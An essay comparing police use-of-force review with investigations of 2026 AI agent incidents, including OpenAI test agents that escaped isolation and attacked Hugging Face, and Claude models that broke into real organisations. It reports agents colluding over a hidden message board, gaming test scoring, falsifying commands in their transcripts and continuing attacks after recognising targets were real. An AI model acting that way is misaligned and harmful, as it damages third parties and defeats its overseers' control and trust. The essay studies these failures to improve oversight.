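# Investigating Harmful Actions by AI Systems: Lessons from Police Use-of-Force Review

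## What an investigation has to establish, in policing and in AI

An AI agent is an AI model that pursues a task over many steps by using software tools, such as a web browser or a command line. Companies use agents to write programs, answer customers and test computer security. Because an agent acts without a person approving every step, it can do damage that nobody ordered, and somebody then has to work out how it happened. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) defines an incident as any event in which the use of an agent directly or indirectly causes harm. Its approach to studying incidents draws on aviation, healthcare and industrial operations, which collect formal reports of accidents and near misses.

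Police departments face a related task whenever an officer injures or kills someone. In a use-of-force review, the police force or an outside body examines an officer's use of physical or deadly force. *Managing Officer-Involved Critical Incidents* (2025), a guide from the Police Executive Research Forum, a Washington association of police leaders, cites a count of 1,164 fatal police shootings in the United States in 2023. Policing resembles AI mainly in the position of the employer. A police department sends its officers out with the power to use force, and after a shooting it also holds much of the evidence about how they used it. An AI company that runs agents is in roughly the same position, since it deploys them and holds much of the evidence about what they did. In both fields, people disagree about whether the inquiry should be run by the organisation itself, outsiders it invites,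 or a body with the legal power to demand evidence.

### Five questions

An inquiry has to answer five questions, whoever runs it: what happened, who or what did it, why, whether it was permissible, and what should change. The answer to one does not settle the next. The Police Executive Research Forum gives the example of an incident in which a prosecutor may find too little evidence to charge an officer, the department may find that the same officer broke several of its policies, and the incident may also show that the policies need work.

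After a police shooting, investigators nearly always know who fired. The decisive issue, in the forum's words, is "why it happened, not who did it". With AI agents, by contrast, the identity of the actor can remain unknown for days, as it did in July 2026. A full identification also has to establish which model acted, which of its many running copies was involved, and which people set up the task and the safeguards.

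METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, published its own list of questions that month. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR wants investigators to find out which models took part, under what conditions, with which safeguards active, and how the agent's reasoning changed. They should also ask whether the agent tried to deceive people or colluded with other copies. To find the root cause, they should ask whether particular training runs reinforced the behaviour, and whether the developer's planned remedies would address it. The list covers most of what an investigation has to establish, but it does not separately ask whether the conduct was permitted, presumably because it starts from conduct that everyone already regards as misbehaviour. A police inquiry cannot start from that assumption, because the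 law allows officers to use force and much of the work is deciding whether it allowed this particular use.

### From the scene to the review board

In the United States, the officers already at the scene begin the investigation. *Best Practices for Investigating an Officer-Involved Critical Incident* (Kollar, 2026) describes the routine. Kollar is assistant superintendent of Ohio's Bureau of Criminal Investigation, a state agency that takes on such cases for local departments, and he has investigated or supervised more than 380 of them. The first officers treat the injured, tape off a larger area than they expect to need, and log everyone who enters. They separate the witnesses, including police officers, so that one person's memory does not contaminate another's. A supervisor or crime-scene technician takes the gun of the officer who fired. Unless an outside agency has already arrived, that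 officer's own department holds nearly all the physical evidence at this point.

After investigators take over, they photograph the officer in uniform, record the lighting, map the scene and collect cartridge cases, weapons and clothing. Other evidence is scattered. The hospital has the wounded person's clothes and medical records, and investigators usually need consent or a search warrant to obtain the records. The medical examiner has the autopsy. Neighbours, shops and bystanders have their own video. The department normally holds the footage from officers' body-worn cameras and patrol cars, but in one shooting that Kollar describes, the officer was wearing a privately owned camera and declined to give criminal investigators the recording.

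Investigators next interview witnesses and the officer. They look for witnesses door to door, since many people will talk if asked but will not come forward. They let the officer tell the whole story without interruption before asking questions. They need that account because, as Kollar puts it, a video shows "what happened but not why", and the American legal test for force depends partly on what a reasonable officer would have perceived at the time. The officer may refuse to be interviewed, at that point or at all, without giving a reason.

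From here the inquiry divides into tracks, which may run together or one after another.

| Inquiry | What it decides | Who runs it | Who holds the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal | Whether the officer committed a crime | The department, another agency, or both; a prosecutor decides on charges | The investigating agency, then the prosecutor |
| Administrative | Whether the officer broke policy or departed from training | Usually the department's internal affairs unit | The department, including any statement it has compelled |
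| Civil | Whether the officer or the department is liable to the person harmed | A court, once that person or the family sues | The agencies involved, which hand over records under the court's rules |
| Force review board | What to change in policy, training, equipment or supervision | Department members, sometimes with civilians | The department |

Many departments have given up sole control of the criminal track. Of the 148 agencies that answered a Police Executive Research Forum survey, 87% did not have sole responsibility for criminal investigations of their own officers. Departments mostly keep the administrative track in-house. Unlike the criminal track, it also covers the officer's conduct before and after the shooting, such as whether the officer escalated the encounter needlessly or was slow to give medical aid. It also lets the department order an officer to talk and fire one who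 refuses.

That power divides the evidence between the administrative and criminal investigations. In *Garrity v. New Jersey* (1967), the US Supreme Court held that prosecutors cannot use against an officer at trial a statement that a public employer obtained by threatening the officer's job, or anything they learned from it. Internal affairs must therefore keep a compelled statement from the criminal investigators, even though it may be the fullest account of the officer's reasons. Partly to avoid this problem, 47% of the surveyed agencies postpone the administrative inquiry until the criminal one is over. Another 30% run the two at the same time, and the rest decide case by case.

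The review board asks what the department itself should do differently. The forum considers this assessment essential and says no department should close a case on the criminal and officer-focused findings alone. Mesa Police Department's *Critical Incident Review* describes the process in one Arizona city. Mesa's homicide unit collects the facts when the shooting happens within the city. A lawyer from the county attorney's office comes to the scene, and that office later decides whether the officer acted lawfully. Meanwhile, internal affairs and the training unit examine policy and tactics. A board of three civilians and five department members then reviews the whole incident and makes recommendations to the chief. The county attorney provides an outside check on whether the officer broke the law. On everything else, the department's own members collect the evidence, assess it and hold most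 of the votes.

### The record an AI agent leaves

The evidence in an AI investigation is quite different. Suppose a furniture shop gives an agent access to its customer database and asks it to delete duplicate accounts. The model first produces some text for its own use: many accounts share an email address, so they are probably duplicates, and the newest one should stay. It issues a command to list the matching accounts, receives the list, issues another command to delete 3,000 of them, and reports that the job is finished. The next morning, customers who share an email address with a spouse find that their order history is gone.

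The chain of thought is the text the model produced before acting. Each command is a tool call, meaning a single action by the agent on outside software. The transcript is the stored record of the whole run, including the shop's instructions, the chain of thought, the commands and their results.

Some of the five questions are easier to answer from a transcript than others. The results of the commands show that 3,000 accounts disappeared, and when. They identify the actor only if the log also records which model and which run used the shop's login, and if no employee was using the same one. The chain of thought points to a careless rule about email addresses as the reason, but it may not include everything that drove the deletion. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, calls reading such text a useful but imperfect tool because models do not always put into words everything that bears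 on their actions. The transcript also shows what the agent was permitted to do, since it contains the shop's instruction, which plainly allowed some deletions and left the rest to judgement. It contains very little about what should change. The shop might restrict the agent's access or keep better backups, or the developer might retrain the model, and choosing between these takes evidence from outside the run.

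### Two cases from 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, was running a cybersecurity test on two of its models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a research model it did not intend to release. Agents running on these models escaped their closed test environment and reached the internet. Between 11 and 13 July they broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), which METR carried out with OpenAI's agreement, reports that about 1,200 agents were in contact with one another, although OpenAI had meant to keep them isolated. About 700 of them joined the attack. According to OpenAI, the agents obtained credentials and a limited amount of internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face found no sign of tampering with its public models and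 datasets.

Hugging Face, the victim, noticed the attack before OpenAI did. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), dated 16 July, reported an intrusion by an autonomous agent system. The company had reconstructed the attack from a log of more than 17,000 events and had informed law enforcement, but it did not know whose model was behind it. The next day OpenAI, as a customer, asked Hugging Face whether the break-in had affected OpenAI's data. On 19 July a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to unusual activity inside its research systems. While investigating this on 20 July, its staff found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored with an outside service. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them during its own clean-up. OpenAI made its part public on 21 July.

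The software developer Willison (2026) noted that this announcement prompted Anthropic to check its own records. Anthropic searched 141,006 test runs and, on 30 July, disclosed in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) that Claude models had entered the real systems of three organisations. The earliest case was in April. In August, while assembling transcripts for METR, Anthropic found a fourth incident, from January, in a set of transcripts that its first search had missed. It then scanned roughly 481 million transcripts and found no other incident of similar or greater severity.

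All four incidents happened in cybersecurity tests from the same outside supplier. The instructions told the model that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. Anthropic gives the following account of the harm:

- Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software in a public repository. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to get into a security company's database.
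- Claude Opus 4.7 took a real company for the fictional target whose name it shared, downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records. Four separate runs attacked this company.
- An unreleased research model broke into the accounts of unrelated third parties and stopped when it recognised that they were real.
- An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into third parties' systems after it had been unable to abort its task.

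Another incident from that summer is easy to confuse with these. On 4 August the UK AI Security Institute reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during the institute's own tests. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) points out that in this case the model was deliberately given internet access.

### Where the comparison holds and where it fails

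Police officers and AI agents both work from general instructions in situations that the people instructing them cannot foresee in detail. None of the prompts in Anthropic's four incidents stated which systems were in scope. The model had to decide that as it worked, much as a patrol officer has to decide whether a call requires force.

The employer's control of the records also has a parallel in policing. The director of the Police Executive Research Forum writes that police departments once "exclusively controlled the evidence". Phone cameras ended that, but AI companies are still closer to the position police departments were in before then. Hugging Face learned a lot from a log of what the intruder did on its machines, but OpenAI had the agents' instructions and chains of thought.

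Motive is contested in both fields. Early coverage of the Hugging Face attack, including The Decoder's, described the agents as stealing the solutions to their test. METR studied the transcripts and concluded that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the automatic scoring worked. Anthropic first attributed its incidents largely to operational error, reasoning that the models believed they were in a simulation. It later withdrew that explanation and wrote that it should not have made such strong claims based on the models' own statements of belief.

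Investigators can routinely put an AI model back in the same situation with one detail changed, which they cannot do with a police officer. In a method called resampling, they rerun the model from a chosen point in the transcript and see whether it acts the same way. When Anthropic did this with the research model that had stopped its attack, the model continued attacking in most of the reruns, so it may have stopped by chance the first time. The reruns provide a kind of evidence about the model's tendencies that no police inquiry can get about an officer's, but they do not settle why the model stopped in the original run.

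A company can also delete a model, or keep it where nobody else can run it. By 23 July OpenAI had shut down all work with the family of research models involved and locked away their weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. It later moved the saved versions to restricted storage and removed the copies from their original locations. This makes sense as a safety measure, but it also means that an outsider needs the consent of the company under investigation to rerun the model, which is why METR's demands include the ability to run every model involved.

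A model has no right to silence. Investigators can question as many copies as they like, without having to keep compelled answers out of a criminal case, as *Garrity* requires for police officers, though the answers may not be reliable. Prosecutors cannot charge a model with a crime, so a court can hold only the company or its people responsible. The inquiry into whether the action was permitted therefore has to cover what they allowed, configured and overlooked.

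An AI investigation can also be much larger than a police inquiry, which deals with a few officers and separates them early to keep their accounts independent. In the OpenAI case, the agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files before any investigator arrived. It is unclear whether 700 copies of two models count as 700 actors or as two. The answer affects the remedy, because retraining a model changes every copy that runs the new version, while retraining an officer changes only that officer.

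Because these differences are so large, evidence from policing can suggest hypotheses about AI investigations but cannot prove them. For example, Kollar advises against showing officers the video before their interview because the interview then tends to become a narration of the footage. A model that can see its transcript while answering questions might similarly narrate the transcript. An AI company could test this by questioning some copies of the model with the transcript and some without.

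## The case for letting the organisation investigate itself

The first argument for an internal investigation is speed. Anthropic began searching its test transcripts on Thursday 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI's announcement about Hugging Face, and halted all its cybersecurity tests the same day. By Friday it had found three incidents. On Monday it notified Irregular, the company that supplied the tests, and began contacting the three organisations that Claude had attacked. The two it reached had not noticed anything. When Anthropic went public on 30 July, it was still discussing an outside review with METR, and it did not announce a signed agreement until September.

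Insiders also know things that the transcripts of an incident do not contain. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes agents taking a hacking test with 898 tasks. OpenAI knew from past results that 198 of them had never been solved by any of its models, and it found that 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with one another came from those 198. An outsider with only the July transcripts would have seen the agents keep trying, but would not have known that every earlier model had failed at nearly all of these tasks.

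Anthropic's inquiry went back even further, to how it had trained Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic had made two versions of the model, one of which was trained with exercises that rewarded it for accepting that a task was blocked. Anthropic chose the other version because staff found it more usable, but now considers dropping the exercises a mistake. Investigators could not have learned of that decision from accounts of the break-ins alone.

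The people who find a fault can often repair it. By 31 August Anthropic had built a monitor that blocks an attempted escape before the command runs, moved its riskiest tests to stronger isolation and restarted them. A quick repair can still miss the underlying problem. In early July OpenAI patched the software its agents were exploiting. It resumed testing on 7 July, and the agents regained internet access the next day.

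Internal investigators can also use confidential evidence that the organisation would not publish. The transcript of a break-in may contain the victim's passwords and customer data. Anthropic initially promised to publish only one transcript, lightly redacted, and held back the rest to protect the organisations affected. Its own investigators could read all of them unredacted. They can also write frankly to colleagues about a weakness that would interest attackers. Police departments have a similar advantage, since they can order an officer to answer questions and can consult personnel files that they would not release to the public.

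### Internal affairs and force review boards

Many police departments have a permanent internal affairs unit, a group of officers who investigate complaints against their colleagues. *Citizen Complaints about Police Use of Force* (Hickman 2006), a report for the US Bureau of Justice Statistics, found that 82% of city departments with at least 100 officers had a full-time unit in 2003. These units do not handle every complaint. In Colorado Springs, for instance, an officer's own commanders dealt with most minor allegations, and internal affairs handled the serious ones.

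An investigation usually ends in one of four findings. "Sustained" means there is enough evidence to justify disciplining the officer. "Not sustained" means there is too little evidence to prove the allegation. "Exonerated" means the officer did what the complaint described but acted lawfully and properly. "Unfounded" means the incident did not happen or the complaint had no basis in fact.

A force review board, like the one in Mesa, does not need a complaint to start work, and in some departments it also advises the chief on whether the force was within policy. The argument for filling such a board with police is their expertise. A firearms instructor can recognise that an officer did what the academy teaches, in which case disciplining the officer would not fix the training. But the instructor may have designed that training, and would then be judging his or her own work.

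### How often internal inquiries find fault

Police departments seldom sustain complaints about force. Terrill and Ingram (2015), in *Citizen Complaints Against the Police*, collected two years of complaints from each of eight American cities, all between 2004 and 2008. They counted 5,563 allegations, treating each allegation against each officer separately. The departments sustained about 11% of these, but only 1.9% of the allegations of improper force (21 of 1,108). No city sustained more than 4.5% of its force allegations, and two sustained none.

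The cities divided the work in five ways. Grouping their results accordingly gives the following picture.

| Who handled complaints | Cities | All allegations sustained | Force allegations sustained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal affairs alone | Fort Wayne, Columbus | 11.8% | 5 of 358 (1.4%) |
| Internal affairs or commanders | Colorado Springs | 10.0% | 1 of 189 (0.5%) |
| Internal affairs or commanders, with citizens reviewing findings or appeals | St. Petersburg, Knoxville, Charlotte-Mecklenburg | 18.6% | 6 of 188 (3.2%) |
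| Internal affairs or commanders, with an independent office receiving complaints | Portland | 2.2% | 4 of 263 (1.5%) |
| Internal affairs, with an independent office investigating serious allegations | Albuquerque | 16.5% | 5 of 110 (4.5%) |

After allowing for the type of allegation, Terrill and Ingram found that the odds of a sustained complaint were 78% higher where citizens reviewed the results of internal affairs investigations than where internal affairs worked alone. The citizens did no investigating of their own. This gives some support to internal investigation, because it suggests that police can do the investigating if someone else reviews the result. But the finding rests on three cities and on complaints of all kinds, and the numbers for force alone are far too small to support a ranking.

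The study also found that, across all eight departments, an officer's commanders had 39% lower odds of sustaining an allegation than internal affairs did, after controlling for the department and for force and discourtesy allegations. Commanders may be more lenient with people they work with every day, and they may also have received weaker cases. Independent offices were no more likely than internal affairs to sustain an allegation.

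Hickman's national figures cover more agencies but are less reliable. He reported that 798 large agencies received 26,556 complaints about force in 2002 and sustained about 8% of those they had closed. City departments with a civilian review board in their area sustained 6%, compared with 11% for those without one, the opposite of the pattern in the eight cities. Years later, according to the USA Today Network, Hickman and his research assistant, Jane Poore, re-examined the survey and found serious flaws. Some agencies had reported complaints of every kind, and others had counted internal investigations or officers' own reports of force. The 8% is therefore a rough figure at best. Terrill and Ingram cite other studies in which the share of force complaints sustained ranged from zero in one Midwestern department to 11.6% across agencies in Washington State.

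None of these numbers measures the true rate of improper force. In a 2002 survey that Hickman cites, three quarters of the people who had experienced police force thought it excessive, but only about one in ten complained to the department. In his data, the most common finding was "not sustained", at 34%, which leaves open what happened. A department could sustain only 2% of its force complaints because its officers are careful and many complainants are mistaken, or because its investigators give colleagues the benefit of every doubt. These studies also cover only complaints, so they do not measure how often a force review board finds force out of policy.

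### Anthropic's three accounts

There are no such statistics for AI companies, and the best evidence about the quality of their internal investigations is a single case in which the investigator changed its mind. Anthropic published three accounts of its incidents in about six weeks.

In July, Anthropic judged them "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". The harness is the software that runs a model and connects it to its tools, while an alignment failure is a fault in how the model itself behaves. Anthropic reached this judgement because the models had believed, "arguably reasonably", that they were still in a simulation. It added that the most recent of the three had stopped when it realised its target was real.

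The July account did include facts that could have led a sceptical reader to a harsher verdict than the company's. It reported that Opus 4.7 had carried on attacking after recognising a real system, and it quoted Mythos 5's reasoning that publishing its malicious package on the real internet would be "NOT okay". But the company's verdict was the one that spread. Fortune (2026) repeated both the operational explanation and the detail about the newest model, and quoted a security researcher, Charlie Eriksen, who found the proactive review encouraging.

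On 31 August Anthropic wrote that it did not see the incidents as "operational issues alone". It now named two faults in the models: motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. It said it had not yet established whether the models had knowingly ignored signs that their surroundings were real.

In its September assessment, Anthropic went further, concluding that the models had been reckless and that their reasoning had been biased towards treating the internet as simulated despite considerable evidence against it. It admitted that it had relied too much on the models' stated beliefs, and explained that its first analysis was only preliminary because it wanted to disclose the incidents quickly. It changed its view after more thorough work, including reruns with altered evidence.

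Anthropic publicly replaced a convenient explanation with a damaging one before any outside investigator had published a different finding about these incidents, which is evidence of its candour. The July mistake did favour the company, however, because it put most of the blame on a setting in a supplier's test environment, which is much easier to fix than a model. Two smaller errors made the incidents look worse than they were. In its September assessment, Anthropic at first said that the malicious package had stayed online for about 90 minutes and that the research model had penetrated several neighbouring systems. On 10 September it corrected these to less than an hour and one system. Three errors are too few to establish a bias, although the one that helped Anthropic concerned the most important question.

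It is also unclear how much credit internal investigation itself deserves. Anthropic had announced in July that it was discussing a review in which METR would see every transcript. It expected outsiders to check its account when it revised it, and might not have revised it otherwise.

The case suggests that an organisation publishing early can reasonably give the facts and leave the cause open. In the first week, Anthropic could establish which models were involved, which organisations they had attacked and roughly what damage they had done, and most of that has held up. Working out why the models did it took weeks longer. Anthropic warned that the July post reflected its current understanding, but still offered a diagnosis.

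### What the searches missed

The count of incidents also needed correcting. Anthropic first scanned about 141,000 transcripts with an agentic search, in which an AI agent decides where to look. It chose this method because of the volume and because it wanted to disclose quickly. The search missed the set of transcripts that held the fourth incident, which staff noticed while assembling material for METR. Preparing for the outside review thus improved the internal one, because it required a complete set of records.

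Anthropic next searched roughly 481 million transcripts, about 3,400 times as many as before, including many from training and from tests unrelated to cybersecurity. A first scan flagged 9.2 million of them, just under 2%, for signs of internet access, such as public network addresses. Claude then reviewed the flagged transcripts and found the four known incidents again, but nothing else as serious.

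This is probably the strongest practical argument for internal investigation in the AI cases. A search on this scale needs the company's storage, its computing power and somebody who knows where all the logs are. The search's weak point is its second stage, in which a Claude model read the records of other Claude models. Anthropic found that Mythos 5's reasoning would have led one of the company's monitors to treat the attack as simulated. The search did find the four known incidents again, but this is only slightly reassuring, because the people who designed it already knew what those incidents looked like.

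Full access is also useful only once somebody decides to look. Anthropic had held the transcript of the fourth incident since January but began searching only after OpenAI's disclosure. According to its August post, it monitored some high-risk tests in real time but mostly ran automated reviews on a sample of transcripts afterwards.

### What the organisation stands to lose

Critics of internal investigation object that the findings may cost the investigator's employer money. Ross (2025), in *Liability Issues for Failing to Investigate Use of Force*, cites settlements of $27 million in Minneapolis after the death of George Floyd and $45 million in New Haven over a man whom police left paralysed. An internal finding that an officer used excessive force can help the injured person's lawyers win a settlement of that size. An AI company has the same worry about lawsuits, and also has to consider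 that regulators could restrict its models and investors could lose confidence.

An organisation can protect itself without lying by ending its search a little early, choosing the milder of two defensible descriptions, or controlling when it releases information. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, dodged journalists' questions about the attack two days after the company's announcement, saying it was still investigating. OpenAI published its technical report on 26 August, five weeks after the announcement. In *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?*, cybersecurity expert Marcus Hutchins told Straight Arrow that the original announcement was "a PR announcement first and a mea culpa second".

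The law does give police departments some reason to investigate themselves, because people also sue them for failing to. Ross reviewed 200 court decisions on such claims, nearly all from federal appeals courts. In *Ingraham v. Kubik* (2022), a sheriff's policy called for investigations of force, but the plaintiff's lawyers found that the office had no record of any, even after six detainees had died from beatings in its jail. The court allowed the claim. Some plaintiffs even complain that a department relied entirely on an outside agency's inquiry, which gives a chief a reason to run his own. But a plaintiff generally has to prove a persistent pattern of missing or inadequate investigations, so a single weak inquiry carries little legal risk. The threat of a lawsuit also gives the department more reason to open an investigation than to find wrongdoing.

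Defenders reply that disclosure and outside checks can make up for the conflict of interest. The higher odds of sustained complaints in cities with citizen review are consistent with this. Among AI companies, OpenAI engaged the security company CrowdStrike to validate its key findings, and Anthropic released the full Mythos 5 transcript so that others could test its analysis. Outside reviewers sometimes disagree with companies in public. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR accepted Anthropic's conclusion that the risk of catastrophe from its July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's own early-warning threshold.

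How well this works depends on what the company lets the reviewer publish. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, disclosed that Anthropic could have vetoed their review, although it removed nothing. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), however, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that the information could help other developers move faster. That may well be true, but without the evidence, readers have to take the reviewer's word in place of the company's.

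Outsiders could settle much of this by reinvestigating a random sample of closed police complaints without seeing the original findings. If they also sustained about 2% of the force allegations, the low rate would mostly reflect the complaints themselves or the difficulty of proving them. If they sustained 15%, it would reflect how the original investigators judged the complaints. Comparing cities cannot separate these explanations, because their officers, complainants and rules differ.

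METR's inquiry into Anthropic's four incidents allows a small comparison of the same kind. The direction of the disagreements matters more than their number, because mistakes that come from self-interest would mostly make the company look better, while hasty ones would sometimes make it look worse.

The searches would be easier to test. An outsider could plant a few dozen realistic break-ins among the stored transcripts without telling the search team what they looked like, and count how many the team found. If it found nearly all of them, Anthropic's statement that 481 million transcripts contained no other serious incident would be much more credible.

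## The case for inviting outside investigators

An organisation that wants people to believe its findings can quickly bring in outsiders to check them, without waiting for a legislature to act. On 29 July 2026, eight days after disclosing its part in the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI agreed terms with METR and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies AI safety. The investigators started work in OpenAI's offices that evening.

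Invited outsiders may also get more cooperation than an adversary would. The investigators spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers, whom METR describes as forthcoming. When usage limits on OpenAI's models slowed the analysis, the company raised them tenfold over the three visits. A company facing an investigator who could prosecute it would probably send every question through its lawyers.

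Outsiders also bring their own questions. A security team responding to a break-in wants to know how the intruder got in and whether it is gone. METR also searched the transcripts for any agent that had tried to warn a human about what the others were doing. Out of roughly 1,300 agents, it found between three and six that had considered giving a warning and none that had given one. One of those that considered it reasoned that reporting exposed credentials was not its task.

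An agreement can protect secrets that might come out in a public inquiry. The private report that METR gave OpenAI quoted more than 100 passages from the agents' chains of thought. To protect its intellectual property, OpenAI allowed only thirty in the public version, and METR paraphrased others. Readers lost some of the wording but could still follow the agents' reasoning. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic argues more generally that some safety evidence would help attackers or competitors if published, so it shows the evidence to outsiders and lets them publish reasoned conclusions. The October post also announced that Anthropic had begun giving a METR team access like an employee's.

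Outside investigators add credibility only if they are willing to contradict their host. METR has done so more than once. In May, for example, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February assessment of the risks from automated AI research and found that the assessment did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about the use of its models, and METR thought the sample was too small and the questions too coarse for Anthropic to learn much about the overall risk. Anthropic continued to work with METR afterward.

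### How the OpenAI inquiry worked

Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt, Redwood's chief scientist, carried out the investigation. The plan was for two days at OpenAI, but OpenAI invited them back twice, and they spent six days there in total. They took no payment, although they used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models, mainly to read transcripts too long for people to read in the time available.

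The agreement limited them to seven questions:

- which models took part, and whether they were meant for release;
- what instructions the agents had received;
- what the agents did, and in what order;
- how they reasoned, and how that changed;
- whether they tried to conceal their actions;
- whether they collaborated, and how;
- whether the test itself contributed to the behaviour.

Six of these questions closely resemble questions from the list METR had published the day before. OpenAI asked for the last question to be included. It was sensible, because the test's developers estimated that 30–40% of the targets were impossible to break into in the intended way, and agents with impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat. It also directed some attention to a test that other people had designed.

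OpenAI set the dates as well, from 26 June to 13 July. It said that the first was when a model first gained administrator access to the internal software store that the agents later used to communicate, and the second was when the last meaningful attack on Hugging Face took place. The end date is defensible for an inquiry into that attack. But agents went on to compromise more of OpenAI's own systems between 13 and 19 July, and OpenAI had found them using unauthorised message boards in training since May. Both fell outside the inquiry, and so did several other matters:

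- whether the agents had used the same message board to attack anyone else;
- whether the attack was part of a wider pattern of misbehaviour;
- whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances;
- how training had produced the behaviour, and how to correct it;
- how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked, and how far the security breach extended;
- whether OpenAI's own investigation and planned repairs were adequate.

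The investigators also could not query or rerun the research model that accounted for about 95% of the agents in the attack. OpenAI had cut off access to it and said that its own researchers could not use it either. The investigators could request data from OpenAI's systems but could not search those systems directly. They did not see OpenAI's report on the incident before it came out, so they could not check its claims.

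The inquiry covered about half of METR's own list. The investigators could describe what the agents did and the reasons the agents gave, but they had to leave finding the cause and fixing it to OpenAI.

### How more evidence changed the findings

OpenAI chose the first transcripts by searching for signs of the break-in, such as mentions of Hugging Face's internal systems or the vulnerabilities the agents had exploited. A search like that finds the agents that broke in, but it can easily miss those that organised the work, shared tools or experimented with ways to fool the test. The investigators' understanding changed considerably as they received more transcripts.

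| Visit | Transcripts available | What the investigators could establish |
|---|---|---|
| 29–31 July | About 80, then about 200 more | Too little for confident conclusions |
| 5–6 August | About 285 | The agents' attitude to ethical limits and the main kinds of message, but not how sophisticated the coordination was |
| 15–16 August | About 1,300, including 1,196 from a broader search | Who had organised the large projects, how these developed, and that some agents had falsified commands in their own transcripts |

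The investigators themselves discovered that the selected transcripts were incomplete. They took a random sample of messages from the agents' message board, picked out the 15 about the Hugging Face attack, and could match only three to the transcripts of the agents that wrote them. OpenAI searched more thoroughly and matched six. It then repeated the check with about 300 messages, traced a quarter of them, and used the results to estimate that the selected transcripts held roughly 30% of the relevant activity.

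OpenAI then offered the larger set, which it had selected with a much simpler rule: every run of the test in the relevant week that contained the message board's address. The investigators tested this set too. Of 100 random messages, they matched 93 to the exact action that produced them and six more to a probable author, leaving one unexplained. METR concluded that its transcripts now covered well over 95% of the agents' activity on the board, apart from a small amount missing from individual transcripts.

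The smaller set had misled the investigators about one agent's role. The word "PHASEONE" kept appearing in the agents' messages, and the investigators at first took it for a stage in one of the collective projects. They learned only on the third visit that it was the name of one of the main organisers, an agent that had directed hundreds of assignments to others and, while active, had sent about a tenth of all the assignments on the board.

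It would be unfair to accuse OpenAI of concealing the missing data. On 3 August the investigators had offered to proceed with the data they had, provided they could describe its limits, and OpenAI accepted because assembling a complete set would take much longer. A report published at that stage would have disclosed its gaps but still been badly incomplete. OpenAI deserves credit for supplying the rest once the sampling showed how much was missing. But the investigators had no right to it, and a company with more to hide could have withheld it and published the incomplete report.

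The sampling test is probably the most useful method for other inquiries to copy. It works whenever investigators can check the files they are given against an independent record of the same events, which in this case was the message board. A police reviewer, for example, could draw a random sample of emergency calls and ask the department for the body-camera footage of each one.

### The company's hand in the report

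OpenAI could redact any information that was not already public, but the investigators had secured the right to describe the scope and terms of their work. They opened the report with a statement about what OpenAI had removed. According to METR, OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions except where the text says so. The marked redactions include some background on how the research model was trained and used, and details of the crashes that sometimes erased part of an agent's transcript.

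OpenAI also commented on the drafts, and the investigators changed some of the structure, emphasis and tone in response. Comments from insiders can correct mistakes, but they can also soften a report in ways that a statement about redactions would not reveal.

METR is unusually frank about the pressure this creates. It depends on good relations with AI companies, and it did not want to discourage them from calling in outsiders after the next incident. In a footnote, METR acknowledges that "these considerations impacted judgment calls we made" during drafting, editing and redaction, but it stands by its substantive conclusions. It does not identify these calls, so readers cannot tell whether they concerned minor wording or something more serious.

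Outside investigators can be captured, meaning they come to serve or depend on the companies they assess, even if they refuse a fee. Anthropic has said that an evaluator should not own shares in the company it evaluates or depend on it financially or operationally. METR does not take payment from the companies for these assessments, but it still depends on them for access because it cannot investigate a company that will not let it in.

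Some critics of the OpenAI inquiry refuse to call it independent. They point out that the company chose the dates, agreed to the questions, could delete text and can decline to invite the same people again, yet it gets good publicity for submitting to outside scrutiny. They also think three people were far too few for an incident of this size. Several praise the investigators and blame OpenAI for the terms. Others suspect that the company was mainly protecting research secrets about the model it had locked away.

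METR considers the inquiry a strong precedent. OpenAI brought in outsiders while its own investigation was still running, gave them more than a thousand unredacted transcripts, and found more data when they asked for it. Without the invitation, the public would have had only OpenAI's account.

Both sides have a point, but they are judging different things. The findings on the seven questions look fairly dependable because the final evidence was nearly complete and the conclusions did not flatter OpenAI. METR found, for example, that agents had recognised the attack as out of scope and joined in anyway. The investigation's narrow scope was a bigger problem than the redactions. Even with full control over the wording, an outsider could not have told the public why OpenAI's training had produced such agents. Whether this is a good precedent depends on the next company, which could treat OpenAI's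 terms as a minimum or as the most that anyone can expect.

### The agreement with Anthropic

The written terms of Anthropic's agreement with METR, announced in September, are more generous. The agreement covers all four Claude incidents and runs for eight weeks, compared with the two days OpenAI first planned. The two sides can extend it, and Anthropic says it intends to give METR as much time as METR thinks necessary.

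METR may also examine transcripts from outside the period of the incidents. That should let it look for a wider pattern, which the OpenAI agreement ruled out. Anthropic's employees may share confidential information with the investigators, so METR can ask about decisions that don't appear in any transcript. These incidents are also simpler, because there were only seven runs and each involved a single agent.

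METR does not appear to have reported yet. If the eight weeks began when Anthropic announced the agreement, they ended in early November. On 5 December METR's home page featured its OpenAI investigation and two other studies of Anthropic, but nothing on the four incidents. The agreement allows for an extension, and the OpenAI inquiry also took longer than planned, so a delay is not evidence of obstruction. Still, readers have had Anthropic's account of its own models for about three months without METR's.

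### Who decides what the public can read

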